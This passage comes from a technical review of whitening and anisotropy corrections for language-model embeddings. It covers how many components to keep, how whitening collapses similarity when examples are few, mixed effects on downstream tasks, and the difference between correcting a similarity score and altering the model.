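| Whitened, all 768 components | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| Whitened, top 50 components | 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.0 |

Before whitening, the matching pair has a much higher similarity than unrelated pairs. Full whitening gives the 718 components of pure noise the same weight as the 50 useful ones, which makes the match hard to recognize. Keeping only the top 50 components solves the problem in this example.

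*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitened Llama-2-7B's 4,096-dimensional representations to select training examples. Of the seven output sizes it compared, from 128 to 4,096 dimensions, 768 worked best. The remaining directions may have contained mostly noise, or there may have been too little data to estimate their small variances well.

The inflection probes on GPT-2 suggest that low-variance components can carry real information, so the number of components to keep has to be chosen by testing on the task itself.

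Whitening can also erase all similarity information when there are too few examples. If a researcher whitens n examples using their own statistics, and n is no larger than the number of coordinates, every pair generally ends up with a cosine of −1/(n − 1). With 1,000 examples and 4,096 coordinates, two paraphrases would be as similar as two unrelated sentences. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) connects this kind of information loss to worse generalization in models trained on whitened data. Adding a small constant to every variance, as Ono and colleagues did, keeps the cosines from all becoming equal.

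### Effects on tasks

Corrections do not help on every task. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) advises against whitening embeddings before classification and reports that the effect of whitening on sentence similarity varies by model. The paper conjectures that whitening helps only models without fine-tuning. Ono and colleagues' results only partly fit this conjecture, because whitening lowered sentence scores in ordinary BERT as well as in SimCSE-BERT.

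Like standardization, full whitening does not change what the best possible linear classifier can predict, so lower accuracy must come from how the classifier learns. For example, a weight penalty favors high-variance directions. Whitening removes that advantage, which can lower accuracy if those directions predict the label.

Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, found that anisotropy had only a limited effect on how well sentence embeddings cluster, even though clustering depends directly on distances. They applied several transformations to the embeddings and compared how evenly the results were spread with how well they formed meaningful groups. A more even space is therefore not a reliable sign of better embeddings.

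In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned models with a training term that could encourage or discourage even variance across dimensions. When they encouraged it, the early layers changed most, and the later layers remained highly anisotropic. They see this as evidence that outliers in the last layers are crucial to the model's decisions. But the term measured the variance of token representations from all layers together, so training could satisfy it by changing whichever layers were easiest to change. The result suggests that the late layers are harder to even out, but it doesn't show that their outliers carry information.

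### Correcting a measurement without changing the model

Most of the ablation evidence does not count against correcting a similarity score. Timkey and van Schijndel standardize copies of the hidden states after the model has produced them, so the correction cannot make the model's predictions worse. Kovaleva and colleagues found that ablating certain coordinates damages BERT, but this shows only that BERT depends on those coordinates while it runs.

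For some tools, the correction is simply part of the formula. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a probe that scores a hidden state x by θᵀC⁻¹x, where θ is the difference between two class means and C is a covariance matrix. With W = C^(−1/2), this equals

(Wθ) · (Wx),

the dot product of the two vectors after whitening. It is also an ordinary linear probe on the raw hidden state, with weights C⁻¹θ. Whitening here changes how the probe weighs the coordinates and deletes nothing from the model.

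This defense doesn't apply when the corrected vectors go back into the model. Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2 that an SAE trained without outlier tokens can ruin predictions if its reconstructions replace those tokens' hidden states. Steering with a corrected direction also changes the hidden state, and penalties during fine-tuning change the weights.

The defense also does not show that the corrected score measures the right thing. If a model relies on an outlier dimension, a score that ignores it leaves out part of what the model does. The uncorrected score has a similar problem, because it weights coordinates by size rather than by their effect on the output. To check what a correction removes, a researcher can train one classifier to predict a label from the removed part and another to predict it from the remainder. If only the first succeeds, the correction has removed the information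 about the label. If both succeed, the information is redundant, and a similarity score may still reflect it after the correction.
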